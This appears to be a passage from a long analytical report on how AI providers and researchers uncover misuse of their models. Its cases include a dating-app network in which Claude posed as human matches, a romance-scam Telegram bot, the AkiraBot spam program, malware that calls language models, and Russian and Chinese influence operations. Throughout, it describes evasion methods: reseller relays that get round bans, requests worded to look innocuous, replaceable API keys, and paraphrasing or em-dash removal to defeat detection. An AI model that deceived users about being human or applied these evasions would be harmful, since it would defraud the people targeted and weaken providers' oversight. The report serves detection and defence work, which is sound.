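Anthropic banned the accounts and organisations that it attributed to the studio, including a "fleet of throwaway organizations" and accounts held directly by the studio's employees. Most of the accounts belonged to Chinese reseller relays, which let the studio replace lost accounts and avoid Anthropic's regional restrictions on using Claude. Anthropic says that its broader enforcement against account abuse often catches such accounts.

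A provider can shut down part of a fraud without understanding it. Anthropic may have banned some of the studio's accounts because they shared infrastructure with other banned accounts, before anyone there had heard of the dating apps. That kind of enforcement doesn't require judging whether a flirtatious message is honest, but it depends on the operator having something else to hide. A studio in a permitted country, with its own bank card and a real company name, could have run the same apps without triggering it.

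Anthropic told the other AI companies what it knew about their part in the operation, and told Apple and Google who the publishers were and how the apps evaded review. Telling Apple and Google may have hurt the operation more than the account bans did, because a studio can open a new model account but loses its main route to new users if an app store removes it. Anthropic does not report whether the stores removed the apps, how it first found the operation or how long the apps had been running.

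### The Telegram bot of 2025

Anthropic describes the dating network as similar to an earlier case in which the customers were the scammers themselves. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a Telegram bot with over 10,000 monthly users that offered several companies' models for romance scams. Its operator advertised Claude as the "high EQ model", the one with the most emotional intelligence, and used other models to generate images. The bot's messages were mostly in Chinese, and its users targeted people in the United States, Japan and Korea.

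Anthropic got the case from an independent researcher. Frank on Fraud's *SUPER-AI Scammers ChatGPT* (2025), a post on the researcher's blog, shows that scammers typed their requests into a Telegram channel with more than 81,000 members, where other people could read them. One scammer asked for an English version of a note telling "Peter" that the writer missed their talks, worried that too little rest would raise his blood pressure, and thought his daughter was beautiful. That request contains nothing a classifier would flag. But members of the same channel also asked for custom compliments, face swaps and a picture to show that the sender had been in hospital, so anyone who read through the channel could tell that the note to Peter was for a scam.

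The context missing from the requests was available in both cases, but the researcher found it far more easily in 2025. The bot's operator had to attract scammers, and did so in a channel that outsiders could enter. The studio was attracting daters, who saw an ordinary dating app, so it didn't need to tell anyone except its own staff and workers that most of the profiles were artificial.

The bot also depended on scammers to copy each reply into a chat with a victim, whereas the studio's software delivered Claude's messages automatically. The two user counts are therefore hard to compare, because the bot's 10,000 users may each have been deceiving several people, while the dating network's 25,000 were the people being deceived. Banning the bot's access to one model would not have closed the channel, which had over 131,000 members according to a later post, Frank on Fraud's *How ChatGPT Helps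 Scammers Execute Killer Fraud Schemes*.

### Reviewing products and verifying customers

If the missing facts lie in the product, the obvious remedy is for the provider to examine it. A reviewer would have needed only the advertising and the system prompt to see the deception, because the studio promised that every match was human while telling Claude to pose as the matches. The studio could hide its payment system from reviewers, but it could hardly hide a promise meant to attract customers.

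The reviewer would first have to know which app the requests came from, and a relay hides that. Even companies that routinely review apps miss things. AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reports that Apple removed 19 apps with sexually abusive deepfake tools behind ordinary features after an investigation uncovered the network. A model provider would have a wider range of products to review, since its customers also build websites, internal tools and prototypes that never go through an app store. Honest developers would have to wait for approval before trying out an idea, and perhaps again after each change. They would also have to show unreleased products to a possible competitor.

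A provider could limit reviews to customers who run humanlike personas for the public on a large scale. This would spare most developers, but it would give dishonest ones a reason to keep each account small. If the dating network had spread its 169,000 daily messages evenly over 100 accounts, each account would have handled fewer than 1,700.

Labels that developers supply themselves are cheaper. By January 2027, Apple will require new declarations from developers and an 18+ rating for dating apps and for AI companions that offer romantic or sexual interaction, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026). Because both kinds of app get the same rating, users won't be able to tell from it whether their matches are people.

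Verifying the business behind an account would at least make throwaway accounts harder to create, though perhaps not much harder. Anthropic's investigation of illicit distillation found relay services creating thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards. The services also used API keys stolen from legitimate companies, and a key stolen from a verified company would presumably pass as verified. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used by operators affiliated with the Chinese firm Alibaba, the operators quickly moved to a second pool.

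Verification has a deeper limit because it establishes who a customer is, but not what the customer tells its users. The Social Discovery Group is an established company with a head office in Malta, and checking its registration would not help anyone decide whether the complaints about its sites are justified. Such checks would mainly burden students, hobbyists and small firms without much paperwork, while a well-funded fraudster could set up a real company to pass them.

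A provider could instead forbid romantic personas altogether, so that users' beliefs would no longer matter. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, seemed to favour something like this when she said that Claude can never be "your partner" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei warns against AI girlfriends and boyfriends*). A ban would also rule out products like Blush. Its chief product officer, Rita Popova, said that people got a lot of value from practising romantic conversation, although she was describing her own company's product.

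A narrower rule seems more promising. Claude could play any persona but admit to being an AI whenever a user sincerely asked, regardless of the system prompt. Anthropic would not need to know who the customer was or how it advertised. An honest companion app would lose little, because its users already know they are talking to an AI. Claude would sometimes mistake a playful question for a serious one, though, and spoil the scene. The studio could have evaded the rule by passing suspicious users to its gig workers, which costs money, or by discarding honest answers and asking Claude again. Those repeated requests would appear in Anthropic's own traffic and be much harder to explain as roleplay.

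## AkiraBot, a spam program discovered at the receiving end

Anthropic could read the dating studio's requests but could not easily see the product behind them. In the AkiraBot case, outside researchers obtained the product itself, a spam program that generated its messages through OpenAI's API. *AkiraBot*, published in April 2025 by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes what they found in the program's files.

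The program advertised to small and medium-sized businesses through the contact forms and chat boxes on their websites. It promoted a search engine optimisation service that promised to get a site onto Google's front page for about $30 a month. 404 Media's *Scammers used OpenAI to flood the web with SEO spam* calls the service a scam.

### How the program wrote and posted its messages

AkiraBot worked through a list of websites its operator selected. It copied the text of each site and inserted it, with the site's name, into a template prompt that contained a rough outline of the advert. It sent the prompt to GPT-4o mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, which returned a message with a short description of the business. The program then posted the message on the site and logged the result. Much of the rest of its code dealt with the checks websites use to keep out bots.

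Spam filters often rely on repetition. After people report a message, a filter can block further copies of it, as well as small variations that share much of its wording. AkiraBot's messages had little wording in common. A bakery might get a compliment on its wedding cakes and a dentist a remark about evening appointments, each followed by a differently worded version of the same pitch. SentinelLABS thinks this variation probably helped the messages get through.

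The program also changed the domain it advertised from one message to the next. Because the text now varies too, SentinelLABS still considers the domains the easiest thing to block, and it published a list of 34 of them.

Repeated wording had also helped investigators. SentinelLABS matched a spam comment from 2023 to a template in the program's files, which would have been much harder if a model had rewritten the comment for each site.

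### What the program's own logs show

The figures for AkiraBot's reach come from logs the program kept for its operator. The logs list more than 420,000 different domains it had targeted since September 2024. Files from January 2025 record more than 80,000 domains as successfully spammed and about 11,000 as failures.

SentinelLABS puts the number of sites spammed at "at least 80,000". That figure comes only from the January files, where successes outnumber failures by about seven to one, while the figure of 420,000 sites comes from all the logs, so dividing the first by the second doesn't give the program's success rate. SentinelLABS doesn't explain what happened at the remaining sites.

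These logs are probably more reliable than the Cambodian scam worker's progress reports, because the worker had reason to impress a supervisor. But a logged success means only that the program recorded a message as posted. The website may then have filtered it out, or the owner may have deleted it unread. Some messages certainly arrived, because a few people complained about the spam in one-star Trustpilot reviews. The logs do not show how many site owners paid for the service.

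### Why the requests looked ordinary

AkiraBot's system prompt began with "You are a helpful assistant that generates marketing messages." An honest marketing firm could use the same instruction and also include details from a recipient's website. OpenAI forbids using its output for spam. But whether a message is spam depends largely on how many strangers receive it and whether they agreed to receive it, and neither fact appears in a request for one message.

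The volume was also unremarkable. If AkiraBot requested one message for each of the 420,000 sites over about seven months, it averaged roughly 2,000 requests a day, a small fraction of the dating network's traffic.

A reviewer who compared many of the requests might have become suspicious, because AkiraBot sent OpenAI text from thousands of businesses to sell them all the same service. An agency with thousands of clients would normally write adverts for each client's business. Still, the comparison would show only that somebody was preparing messages on a large scale, which could be an aggressive but lawful sales campaign. OpenAI has not said whether it had noticed the activity before SentinelLABS contacted it.

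### From the program to the account

SentinelLABS doesn't say how it obtained the program. It had several archives with dissimilar names, such as "shopbotpyv2" and "petar_bot", but every version contained the same proxy service login and one of two OpenAI API keys. The researchers concluded that one actor was probably behind them all.

An API key is a string of characters that a program must send with each request, like a password, and some developers write it directly into their code. An outsider who finds the key can't tell whose it is, but the provider can look up its account. After SentinelLABS shared its research, OpenAI replied that "the API key involved is disabled" and that it would also disable any associated assets it found. The reply refers to one key, although the researchers had found two, and neither company named the account holder.

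A provider can use a report like this to disable the key and investigate the account behind it. The account has payment details and perhaps other keys. Its stored logs, if they still exist, contain the prompts, and the provider can search for other accounts that send the same ones. The captured code shows what the program did with the model's answers, which the logs don't include.

Each of these steps can fail. If the operator stole the key, the account belongs to someone else. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) describes a thriving black market in hijacked keys. If the operator bought access through a reseller relay, the program may contain only a key that the relay issued, which the provider would not recognise. The logs may also be gone. OpenAI deletes prompts after 30 days by default, and AkiraBot had been running for about seven months when SentinelLABS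 published its report, so most of the prompts had probably been deleted.

Disabling the key may not have hindered AkiraBot's operator much. He ran the program himself, apparently on Windows servers, so he could have opened another account and put in a new key.

### Searching for keys and prompts in malware

Malware is easier to capture than a program like AkiraBot because it has to reach its victims' machines. Some recent malware also calls a model while running, so it needs a prompt and a way to access the model. In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe how SentinelLABS used both to search VirusTotal, a Google-owned service where people upload suspicious files.

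One search looked for API keys, which have recognisable formats that differ between providers. Over a year it found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless programs whose developers had exposed a key by mistake, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. Finding a key is therefore very weak evidence that a program is malicious, but a key can link a known malicious program to an account.

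The other search looked for prompts inside programs and used a language model to judge whether they seemed malicious. Prompts are more informative because they describe what the developer wanted. This search led the researchers to MalTerminal, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write ransomware or code for controlling a machine remotely. MalTerminal may be the earliest known malware of this kind. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anyone deployed it, and its author may have built it as a demonstration or to test a client's defences.

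Google Threat Intelligence Group has found several more examples. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, covers PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, the first malware the group had seen call a model during execution. The group described HONESTCUE the following February, and PROMPTSPY in the May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The newest program in the table is NIK C2, which Raghuprasad (2026) of Cisco's security research group Talos reported in October in *NIK C2*.

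| Program | Model it called | Access it used | Evidence of real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Google's Gemini | A key fixed in the code | Apparently still in testing |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model, through the hosting platform Hugging Face | Access tokens, probably stolen | APT28, a Russian state-backed group, used it against Ukraine |
| HONESTCUE | Gemini | Google does not say | Probably a proof of concept |
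| PROMPTSPY | Gemini | A built-in key that operators can replace remotely | Google found no apps containing it in its store |
| NIK C2 | OpenAI's models | The attacker's key or the victim's | Talos saw it in the wild |

These programs' prompts differ greatly in how much they would reveal to a provider. PROMPTFLUX explicitly requested code to help it avoid antivirus software, so a classifier would have had a fair chance of flagging the request without outside help. HONESTCUE is more like AkiraBot. It requested short pieces of ordinary-looking code and used them to install other malware, and one sample requested only a program that prints a greeting. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged its prompt "not malicious in its own right". An analyst with a copy of HONESTCUE could see what the code was for, but someone reading the same request in Gemini's logs probably could not.

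### When disabling a key works

A provider can disrupt malware more by disabling a key than it could disrupt AkiraBot. If every copy of a program contains the same fixed key, disabling that key cuts them all off from the model, including copies that nobody has found. The program may still do harm in ways that don't depend on the model.

PROMPTSPY infects Android phones and uses Gemini to work out where to tap and swipe on the screen. Its developers seem to have prepared for a provider disabling their key. The operators can send a new key to phones already infected, so disabling one may interrupt the program only briefly. Google disabled the assets connected with PROMPTSPY, and its Play Protect software guards Android phones against known versions, whether or not Google finds the right account.

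PROMPTSTEAL's access tokens were probably stolen, so a captured copy of the malware would lead Hugging Face to the victims of the theft. Disabling the tokens would still cut off the malware, but it would also cut off the tokens' owners until they got new ones, and it would reveal little about APT28.

NIK C2, which attackers use to control infected Windows machines, can make even a live request look like the victim's own. Attackers can have an infected machine send stolen data to OpenAI for analysis. If the attacker supplies no key, the program uses one it finds on the victim's machine. Mascellino (2026) reports in *NIK C2 Malware Can Use Victims’ OpenAI Keys for AI Queries* that OpenAI then bills the victim and records the victim's key in its access logs. The request also comes from the victim's machine, so its network address would not identify the attacker.

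The victim may detect this misuse more easily than OpenAI can. A company knows what it uses its account for and may notice requests that none of its staff made. It may also notice the cost, although a few requests would hardly show up on a large bill. Some thefts of model access are much easier to notice. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

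### How common such malware is

Malware that uses AI is still rare on the computers that Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, protects. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026*, McBroom (2026), who works for the company, analysed 405 samples that involved AI in some way, including malware that only imitated an AI brand or contained AI-written code. Only 12 had appeared on computers running the company's endpoint protection software. The rest, about 97%, existed only on VirusTotal and in sandboxes, which are isolated systems for testing suspicious files. The company cannot count infections on other computers, so the true number of samples in use may be higher. But the result is a good reason not to treat a count of files on VirusTotal as a count of attacks.

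The same caution applies to CLOSEDQUORUM, which *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes as malware that can direct itself without a human operator. It consults several language models to choose its next action, but Decipher's *Researchers Find Windows Malware With Autonomous C2 Functionality* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed its use in an attack. If malware like this spread and the models belonged to different companies, each provider would see only some of the requests, as in the dating case. Defenders who captured a copy could see which models it consulted and alert each provider.

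### Operations that leave no program to capture

When someone copies text from a chatbot and pastes it into a messaging app, the recipient gets no code or key. The romance scammers in Cambodia mostly worked this way, which is one reason a lead from WhatsApp was so useful to OpenAI. Software that stays on an operator's own server is also hard to capture. Anyone could have downloaded the dating studio's apps and taken them apart, but the apps would not have needed to contain a key if the studio's servers sent the requests to Claude.

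Attackers who work by hand may still leave evidence on their own computers. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) analysed prompt logs that Talos had collected from attackers' machines running AI tools such as Claude Code and Cursor. Investigators can use such logs to see what an attacker requested, even if the provider has deleted its own copy. But they need access to the attacker's machine to get the logs, whereas they can get malware from a victim.

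AkiraBot could easily have remained in this category. The owners of tens of thousands of websites received its messages and could have reported the advertised domains, but none of them had the operator's API key. OpenAI could look up the account because SentinelLABS had somehow obtained the operator's private files, which contained the key.

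## Russian propaganda traced by matching generated text to public posts

A provider can compare published text with its stored outputs, even though text pasted from a chatbot doesn't contain an API key. OpenAI did this in a February 2026 case it named "Fish Food". It banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, which The Record's *Russian propaganda network uses ChatGPT to plan influence operations in Africa* describes as a pro-Kremlin media outlet. Rybar, whose name means "fisherman", has about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel.

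The users usually wrote their prompts in Russian and asked for text in Russian, English or Spanish. Some of this text appeared under Rybar's own name. The main user also generated batches of short English comments, and OpenAI found exact copies of many of them on X and Telegram accounts with no declared link to Rybar.

### What one prompt produced

The user once got seven tweets from a single prompt. Investigators found six of them, each posted by a different X account. The most viewed had more than 150,000 views and the least viewed had 57.

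Four comments from another batch appeared on four Telegram accounts. The second post quoted the first and the fourth quoted the third, so readers may have thought that independent commentators were responding to each other. In a third example, the user pasted in an article from REST Media, an outlet that outside researchers have linked to Rybar. The article accused Germany of building an influence network in Moldova. ChatGPT wrote a set of comments about it, and three Telegram channels each posted a different one with a link to the article.

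A batch like this is stronger evidence than the same number of unrelated matches. One matching tweet might be a coincidence, or its author might have copied it from somewhere. But if six seemingly unconnected people each posted a different part of the same private answer, somebody probably distributed the texts.

Matching the generated comments to public posts doesn't identify who posted them. OpenAI could not confirm how the comments reached the accounts, which also sometimes posted text its models had not written. The owner of a large account might work for Rybar, take payment for each post, or pick up comments from a shared channel without knowing ChatGPT wrote them.

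The same user asked for help with proposals for covert campaigns in Africa, including one with an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no real-world activity that fitted the proposals. They were private documents, so there was no published text to match.

### How investigators match a text

OpenAI doesn't publish its procedure, but the basic method starts with an account that already looks suspicious. An investigator chooses a distinctive output from the account's stored logs. A sentence that compares Moldova to a tenant whose landlord keeps changing the locks would be much better than "Europe must wake up", which is useless because many people have written it.

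The investigator then searches for part of that sentence on the open web and on social networks. If the search finds a post, the investigator compares the rest of the wording and checks when the post appeared. A post that appeared an hour after ChatGPT wrote the text fits the theory that someone copied the text. If the post appeared a day earlier, the user may have pasted it into ChatGPT to have it translated or improved, and the match would show only that the user had read the post.

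OpenAI linked ChatGPT activity to a published article in "Trolling Stone", a campaign supporting Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina. The Argentinian edition of *Rolling Stone* had described him as an "extravagant guru". On 26 October 2025, a Russian-speaking user used ChatGPT to edit an article that apparently refuted the magazine's coverage. The article appeared the next day under the name of a seemingly Spanish-speaking journalist. Accounts in the network then cited it in comments under the magazine's social media posts, including posts about music.

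Finally, the investigator maps the accounts that posted the text. Their other posts may match more outputs from the same user, or outputs from a previously unsuspected ChatGPT account. Public details about the accounts can also help. Six Facebook Pages in the Trolling Stone network posed as Argentinian news outlets, and all six were created on 14 or 15 October 2025. Four listed managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. OpenAI had traced ChatGPT users in the operation to the same three countries.

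### Edited and translated text

An exact match requires the same words in the same order, so changing the wording after generation breaks it. A near match allows some differences, and investigators can measure it by how many words two texts share or how similar their meanings are.

| Change made after generation | Exact matching | Near matching |
|---|---|---|
| None | Works if the text is distinctive | Works |
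| Punctuation or a few words | Works on the phrases left intact | Works |
| Paraphrase | Usually fails | Often works on longer texts |
| Translation with another tool | Fails, apart from names, figures and links | Requires a comparison of meaning across languages |

Operators in Trolling Stone and in a Russian operation called "No Bell" tried to hide that a model had written their text by removing em-dashes, which many readers associate with AI. This would defeat a search for a whole sentence that included the dash, but not a search for the words on either side. OpenAI still recognised an almost identical article in the Trolling Stone case. In No Bell, a Ghanaian news website published an article with the dashes removed but not replaced, which garbled the text. Such an edit can support a match, because the published sentence breaks exactly where the stored version has a dash.

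Translation interferes less with matching when the operator uses the provider's own model for it. The Fish Food user wrote prompts in Russian, but ChatGPT produced the English comments, so OpenAI's logs contained the wording that people later published. If the user had taken Russian text from ChatGPT and translated it elsewhere, searching public posts for the logged text would have found nothing.

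### Searching all of a provider's outputs

An investigator can also start with a public text and search the provider's logs for its source. Krishna, Song and colleagues proposed this in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) as a way to detect AI-written text in general, such as fake news articles and homework.

In their method, the provider stores everything its model writes and converts each output into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. It converts the text in question in the same way and looks for the closest stored output:

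score = maxᵢ (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| |yᵢ|)

Here y′ is the vector for the text being checked and yᵢ is the vector for the i-th stored output. The fraction measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, and an unedited copy scores 1. If the highest score exceeds a threshold chosen by the provider, the system treats the text as the model's work. A lower threshold catches more paraphrases but also flags more human writing that resembles a stored output.

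The researchers tested the idea with DIPPER, a paraphrasing model they built. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts, DIPPER reduced the detection rate of an existing detector, DetectGPT, from 70.3% to 4.6%. Retrieval from 15 million stored outputs still found 97.3% of the paraphrases in a set based on books and 80.4% in a set based on Wikipedia.

BM25, a simpler search method that looks for shared words and gives more weight to rare ones, worked better than using vectors to compare meanings. In a test, it found 95.2% of heavily paraphrased GPT-2 text, compared with 75.4% for the vector method. Paraphrases evidently keep many of the original's unusual words. This is encouraging for work on propaganda, because the names of politicians and places are hard to replace.

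Short texts are a bigger problem. When the researchers cut the paraphrased texts to 20 tokens, or roughly 15 English words, BM25 found fewer than a quarter of them. Detection improved rapidly with longer texts and began to level off at about 50 tokens. The method would therefore work better on No Bell's long articles than on a reworded one-line comment.

Later in 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues' *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* tested retrieval against repeated paraphrasing. Retrieval worked well after one round, but its accuracy fell to nearly 50% after five. A survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), points out that the paraphrased texts may no longer have meant the same thing, in which case retrieval was right not to match them. A propagandist may not mind much if the meaning changes, because a comment criticising Ukraine can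 switch to a completely different argument and still serve his purpose.

A classifier that judges whether text looks AI-written would not solve this problem. *ARB* (2026), which introduces a dataset for testing such classifiers, cites an experiment in which their accuracy fell by 12 to 13 percentage points after ChatGPT's answers were translated, summarised or paraphrased. Even a correct result would show only that some model wrote the text, whereas a match in the logs can lead to the account that requested it.

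False matches are a more serious obstacle to retrieval than storage. Krishna and colleagues estimated that storing ChatGPT's outputs would have taken only about five terabytes a month in 2023. But at an error rate of 1%, a social network that submitted a million human-written posts would get about 10,000 false matches. The researchers suggest limiting a search to the period when someone probably generated the text, which would help. They also warn that people could use such a service to learn what is in other users' private conversations, so they would restrict it to trusted users and have it return only a yes or no.

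This kind of search could be useful in cases like No Bell. OpenAI began that investigation after a lead from Meta, which banned the operation's Facebook Pages. OpenAI has not said whether it searched its logs for text from those Pages.

### When only a few exact matches turn up

Anthropic published fewer matches in a case it calls GTG-24015, although the users' text went to some of Russia's best-known media outlets. It banned four accounts whose users used Claude to do editorial work for state media. One user was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who turned Romanian and Moldovan news into Russian articles and spread false claims about Moldova's president before the September 2025 parliamentary election. Others wrote for Sputnik's Spanish-language service or prepared headlines and voiceover scripts for broadcast.

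Anthropic shows one post on the Telegram channel "Sputnik Moldova 2.0" that used Claude's text and had about 2,090 views. It found no other exact match for that post, but slightly different versions of the headlines appeared in RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency. Other pro-Kremlin publications then republished the agency's article. A post by Sputnik Africa on X exactly matched another of Claude's outputs. Anthropic also confirmed that material from Claude went on air in at least one case.

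Exact matches are likely to be few here, because professional editors normally rewrite copy and finding a script in a broadcast requires a recording or transcript. The 2,090 views are therefore a poor guide to how many people encountered the material. Anthropic also had evidence of who the users were and what jobs they did, so the small number of examples doesn't undermine its conclusion that they were supplying state media. But Anthropic could not determine how much of the outlets' total output involved Claude, and it doesn't say how many texts it searched for.

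Republication also makes matches harder to interpret. The users wanted the same story to appear in several outlets so that it would look independently confirmed, but once one outlet publishes Claude's text, others can copy it without any contact with the user. A search may then find ten copies of an article that the user placed only once. Publication times can help identify the first copy if they are accurate.

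### Links that don't depend on matching a model's output

Investigators can sometimes connect material to an operation even when the provider's model did not write it. Many of No Bell's articles appeared under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI could find no trace of him in the university library or Norway's national research archive. The photograph used for him also appeared on a St Petersburg law student's profile on a Russian networking site. Anyone can find 53 articles online by searching for the byline, without access to ChatGPT's logs. However, the byline alone doesn't show that ChatGPT wrote a particular article.

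OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) relies more on how accounts behaved. It describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One, "Data Center Bandwagon", wrote comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. The other, "Tech and Tariffs", criticised American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI found generated text and images from both clusters on X accounts that were probably fake.

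Another group of X accounts claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data, which OpenAI says was untrue. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so there was nothing to match. OpenAI linked them to Tech and Tariffs in other ways:

- They repeatedly interacted with the Tech and Tariffs accounts and shared their posts. One shared post contained ChatGPT's text about American intelligence agencies allegedly hacking mobile networks.
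- Accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours.
- Every account that quoted that post appeared to be fake and dated from late 2025. They had few or no followers, and X later suspended them, apparently without relying on OpenAI's assessment.

Each of these facts has an innocent explanation, since strangers share each other's posts and new users have few followers. Together they make coordination likely. They are weaker evidence that both groups had the same client, because a company that runs fake accounts can have several clients. OpenAI also had a stake in this case, because the false claims were about OpenAI. It calls the connection likely, and it was more cautious about a possible link to an earlier Chinese operation, where the evidence was a shared set of images about the Philippine president.

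In August 2026, OpenAI traced generated posts to a website whose articles its models had not written. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes posts on five platforms that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank based in Israel. Investigators examined 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, some of it attributed to the wrong scholars. An article about Germany was probably machine-translated, because it called the country's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", using the word for "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. According to Fortune (2026), the institute maintained that it was a legitimate think tank, but one of its listed authors had not known the website was using her name.

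### How far the operations spread

A match can show where a text appeared, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. Nimmo (2020) argues in *The Breakout Scale* that researchers cannot practically measure such changes during an operation. They often don't know what its organisers want, either. In 2016, for example, Russian operators arranged two opposing rallies in Houston. One drew fewer than a dozen people and the other an estimated 60, and outsiders cannot say whether the organisers considered that a success.

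The Breakout Scale measures how far an operation's message spreads. A researcher identifies where the operation first placed the message and looks for "breakout moments", when people outside the operation carry it to a new audience. An operation can move up or down the scale's six categories over time.

| Category | What it means | Cases and their ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no spread beyond the original community | Tech and Tariffs |
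| 2 | Spread to new communities on one platform, or use of several platforms without such spread | The network of 70 fake newsrooms |
| 3 | Spread to new communities on several platforms | Fish Food (top end), Burke Institute (lower end) |
| 4 | Coverage in mainstream media | No Bell and Trolling Stone (both low end) |
| 5 | Repetition by celebrities, politicians or other prominent people | None of these cases |
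| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None of these cases |

An operation can rank in a higher category without having a larger audience. Trolling Stone's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but the operation ranks above Fish Food because regional news websites in Argentina published some of its articles. No Bell received the same rating through African news websites. Its most popular Facebook Page had only about 3,000 followers, though the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard reports that Microsoft's news portal MSN republished some of its articles.

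These two ratings also depend on what counts as a breakout. A story has plainly spread if an editor notices it on social media and decides to report it, but when an operator submits a finished article or pays a website to publish it, its appearance shows only that the website accepted it. OpenAI could not confirm how the Argentinian websites came to publish Trolling Stone's articles. Anthropic gives GTG-24015 no rating. The scale fits that case poorly because a state news agency doesn't need to break into the media.

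The scale is also poorly suited to private persuasion. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for operations meant to go viral but underrates those that build relationships or join communities. In one case, people linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group cloned an activist's Telegram account and used Claude to talk to his contacts. Anthropic rated the operation Category 2, but that rating reflects very little of the danger to a person in Iran who confided in the false activist.

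### Why the posting account mattered

The six Fish Food tweets came from the same prompt, but the account that posted the most-viewed one had more than 600,000 followers in January 2026, while the account that posted the least-viewed one had 827. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably explained the difference in views better than the use of AI did.

AI wrote all six tweets, so AI authorship cannot explain why one did better than another. But the comparison contains no human-written tweets, so it doesn't show whether they would have drawn more views. Follower counts don't fully explain the difference either, since the larger account had about 700 times as many followers but its tweet got more than 2,600 times as many views. In an earlier case from OpenAI (2025), videos on a single TikTok channel got between 87 and 63,300 views, although views may depend less on followers on TikTok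 than on X.

Other cases also support the point that an operation benefits from an established audience. In Anthropic's 2026 cases, material had the widest genuine reach when state media distributed it. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports a similar finding from October, that false stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than campaigns that relied on fake accounts.

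This limits what a provider's ban can achieve. OpenAI could ban the Fish Food users' ChatGPT accounts, but it could not take away Rybar's subscribers, and the network already posted material from other sources. Meta could do more about No Bell on Facebook, where it removed 37 accounts and 29 Pages. Neither company controlled the African news websites that had published the articles.

### Where matching fails

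To make a match, investigators need a stored output and a searchable post. It helps to search before a social network removes the posts. Audio and video are harder to search than text, although a watermark embedded by the tool that made them may sometimes help.

This method doesn't work for private messages, even when the provider has kept all the generated text. A romance scammer's message may be distinctive enough to identify at once, but a public search won't find it in a WhatsApp chat.

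## Influence campaigns revealed by their operators' own reports

OpenAI found nothing public that matched the Fish Food user's proposals for Africa, because proposals are private and may never be carried out. A status report is also private, but it describes work its author claims to have done, so investigators can look for signs of that work. In February 2026, OpenAI described a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mainly asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against critics of the Chinese Communist Party in China and abroad.

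### A refusal that did not stop the campaign

In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's first female prime minister. She had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China. The plan had six parts. Operators would post negative comments about Takaichi, accuse her of far-right leanings, and use fake email accounts to pose as foreign residents and complain to Japanese politicians about her stance on immigration. They would also stir up anger about the cost of living and American tariffs, and spread cheerful comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

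ChatGPT refused, and the user stopped writing to it until the end of October, when they asked it to polish a status report. The report covered five of the six parts, leaving out Inner Mongolia, and claimed that the operators had asked Japanese influencers for support. The campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

The campaign could go ahead without ChatGPT because the user already had the target, the themes and most of the methods before asking for help, and the operators could write posts themselves or use another model. ChatGPT might have improved the plan and made the campaign less clumsy. OpenAI later found memes and comments from the campaign, none of which appeared to come from its models.

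The refused request helped the investigation because OpenAI could compare the plan with the later report and see that both described the same campaign. If OpenAI had banned the account as soon as ChatGPT refused, it would have known about a plan but not that anyone had carried it out. The drawback of leaving such an account open is that the user can keep using the model, though in this case the model mostly improved the writing in the user's paperwork.

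### Checking the user's claims in public sources

The status report named a hashtag the operators had launched, which translates as "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI searched for it and found a small number of posts on X, the art-sharing site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, starting in late October. The posts carried memes on the themes in the report, and many of the accounts were created in the same weeks. In November a more idiomatic Japanese version of the hashtag appeared. One YouTube channel used both versions for the same video, which suggests that the operators corrected their Japanese.

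OpenAI also checked claims about older operations, with mixed results.

| Claim in the user's reports | What OpenAI found in public | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Operators launched a hashtag against Takaichi | A few posts with that hashtag, from late October 2025 | Which unit ran the accounts |
| Operators spread a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died | An obituary on X from August 2023, and a news report on similar posts | Whether the user's colleagues posted them |
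| Thousands of false complaints got the dissident Hui Bo's X account restricted | A restriction on the account in November 2025 | Whether the complaints caused it |
| Operators created Bluesky accounts that posed as dissidents | Five false Hui Bo accounts, all created on 5 December 2024 | Who created them |
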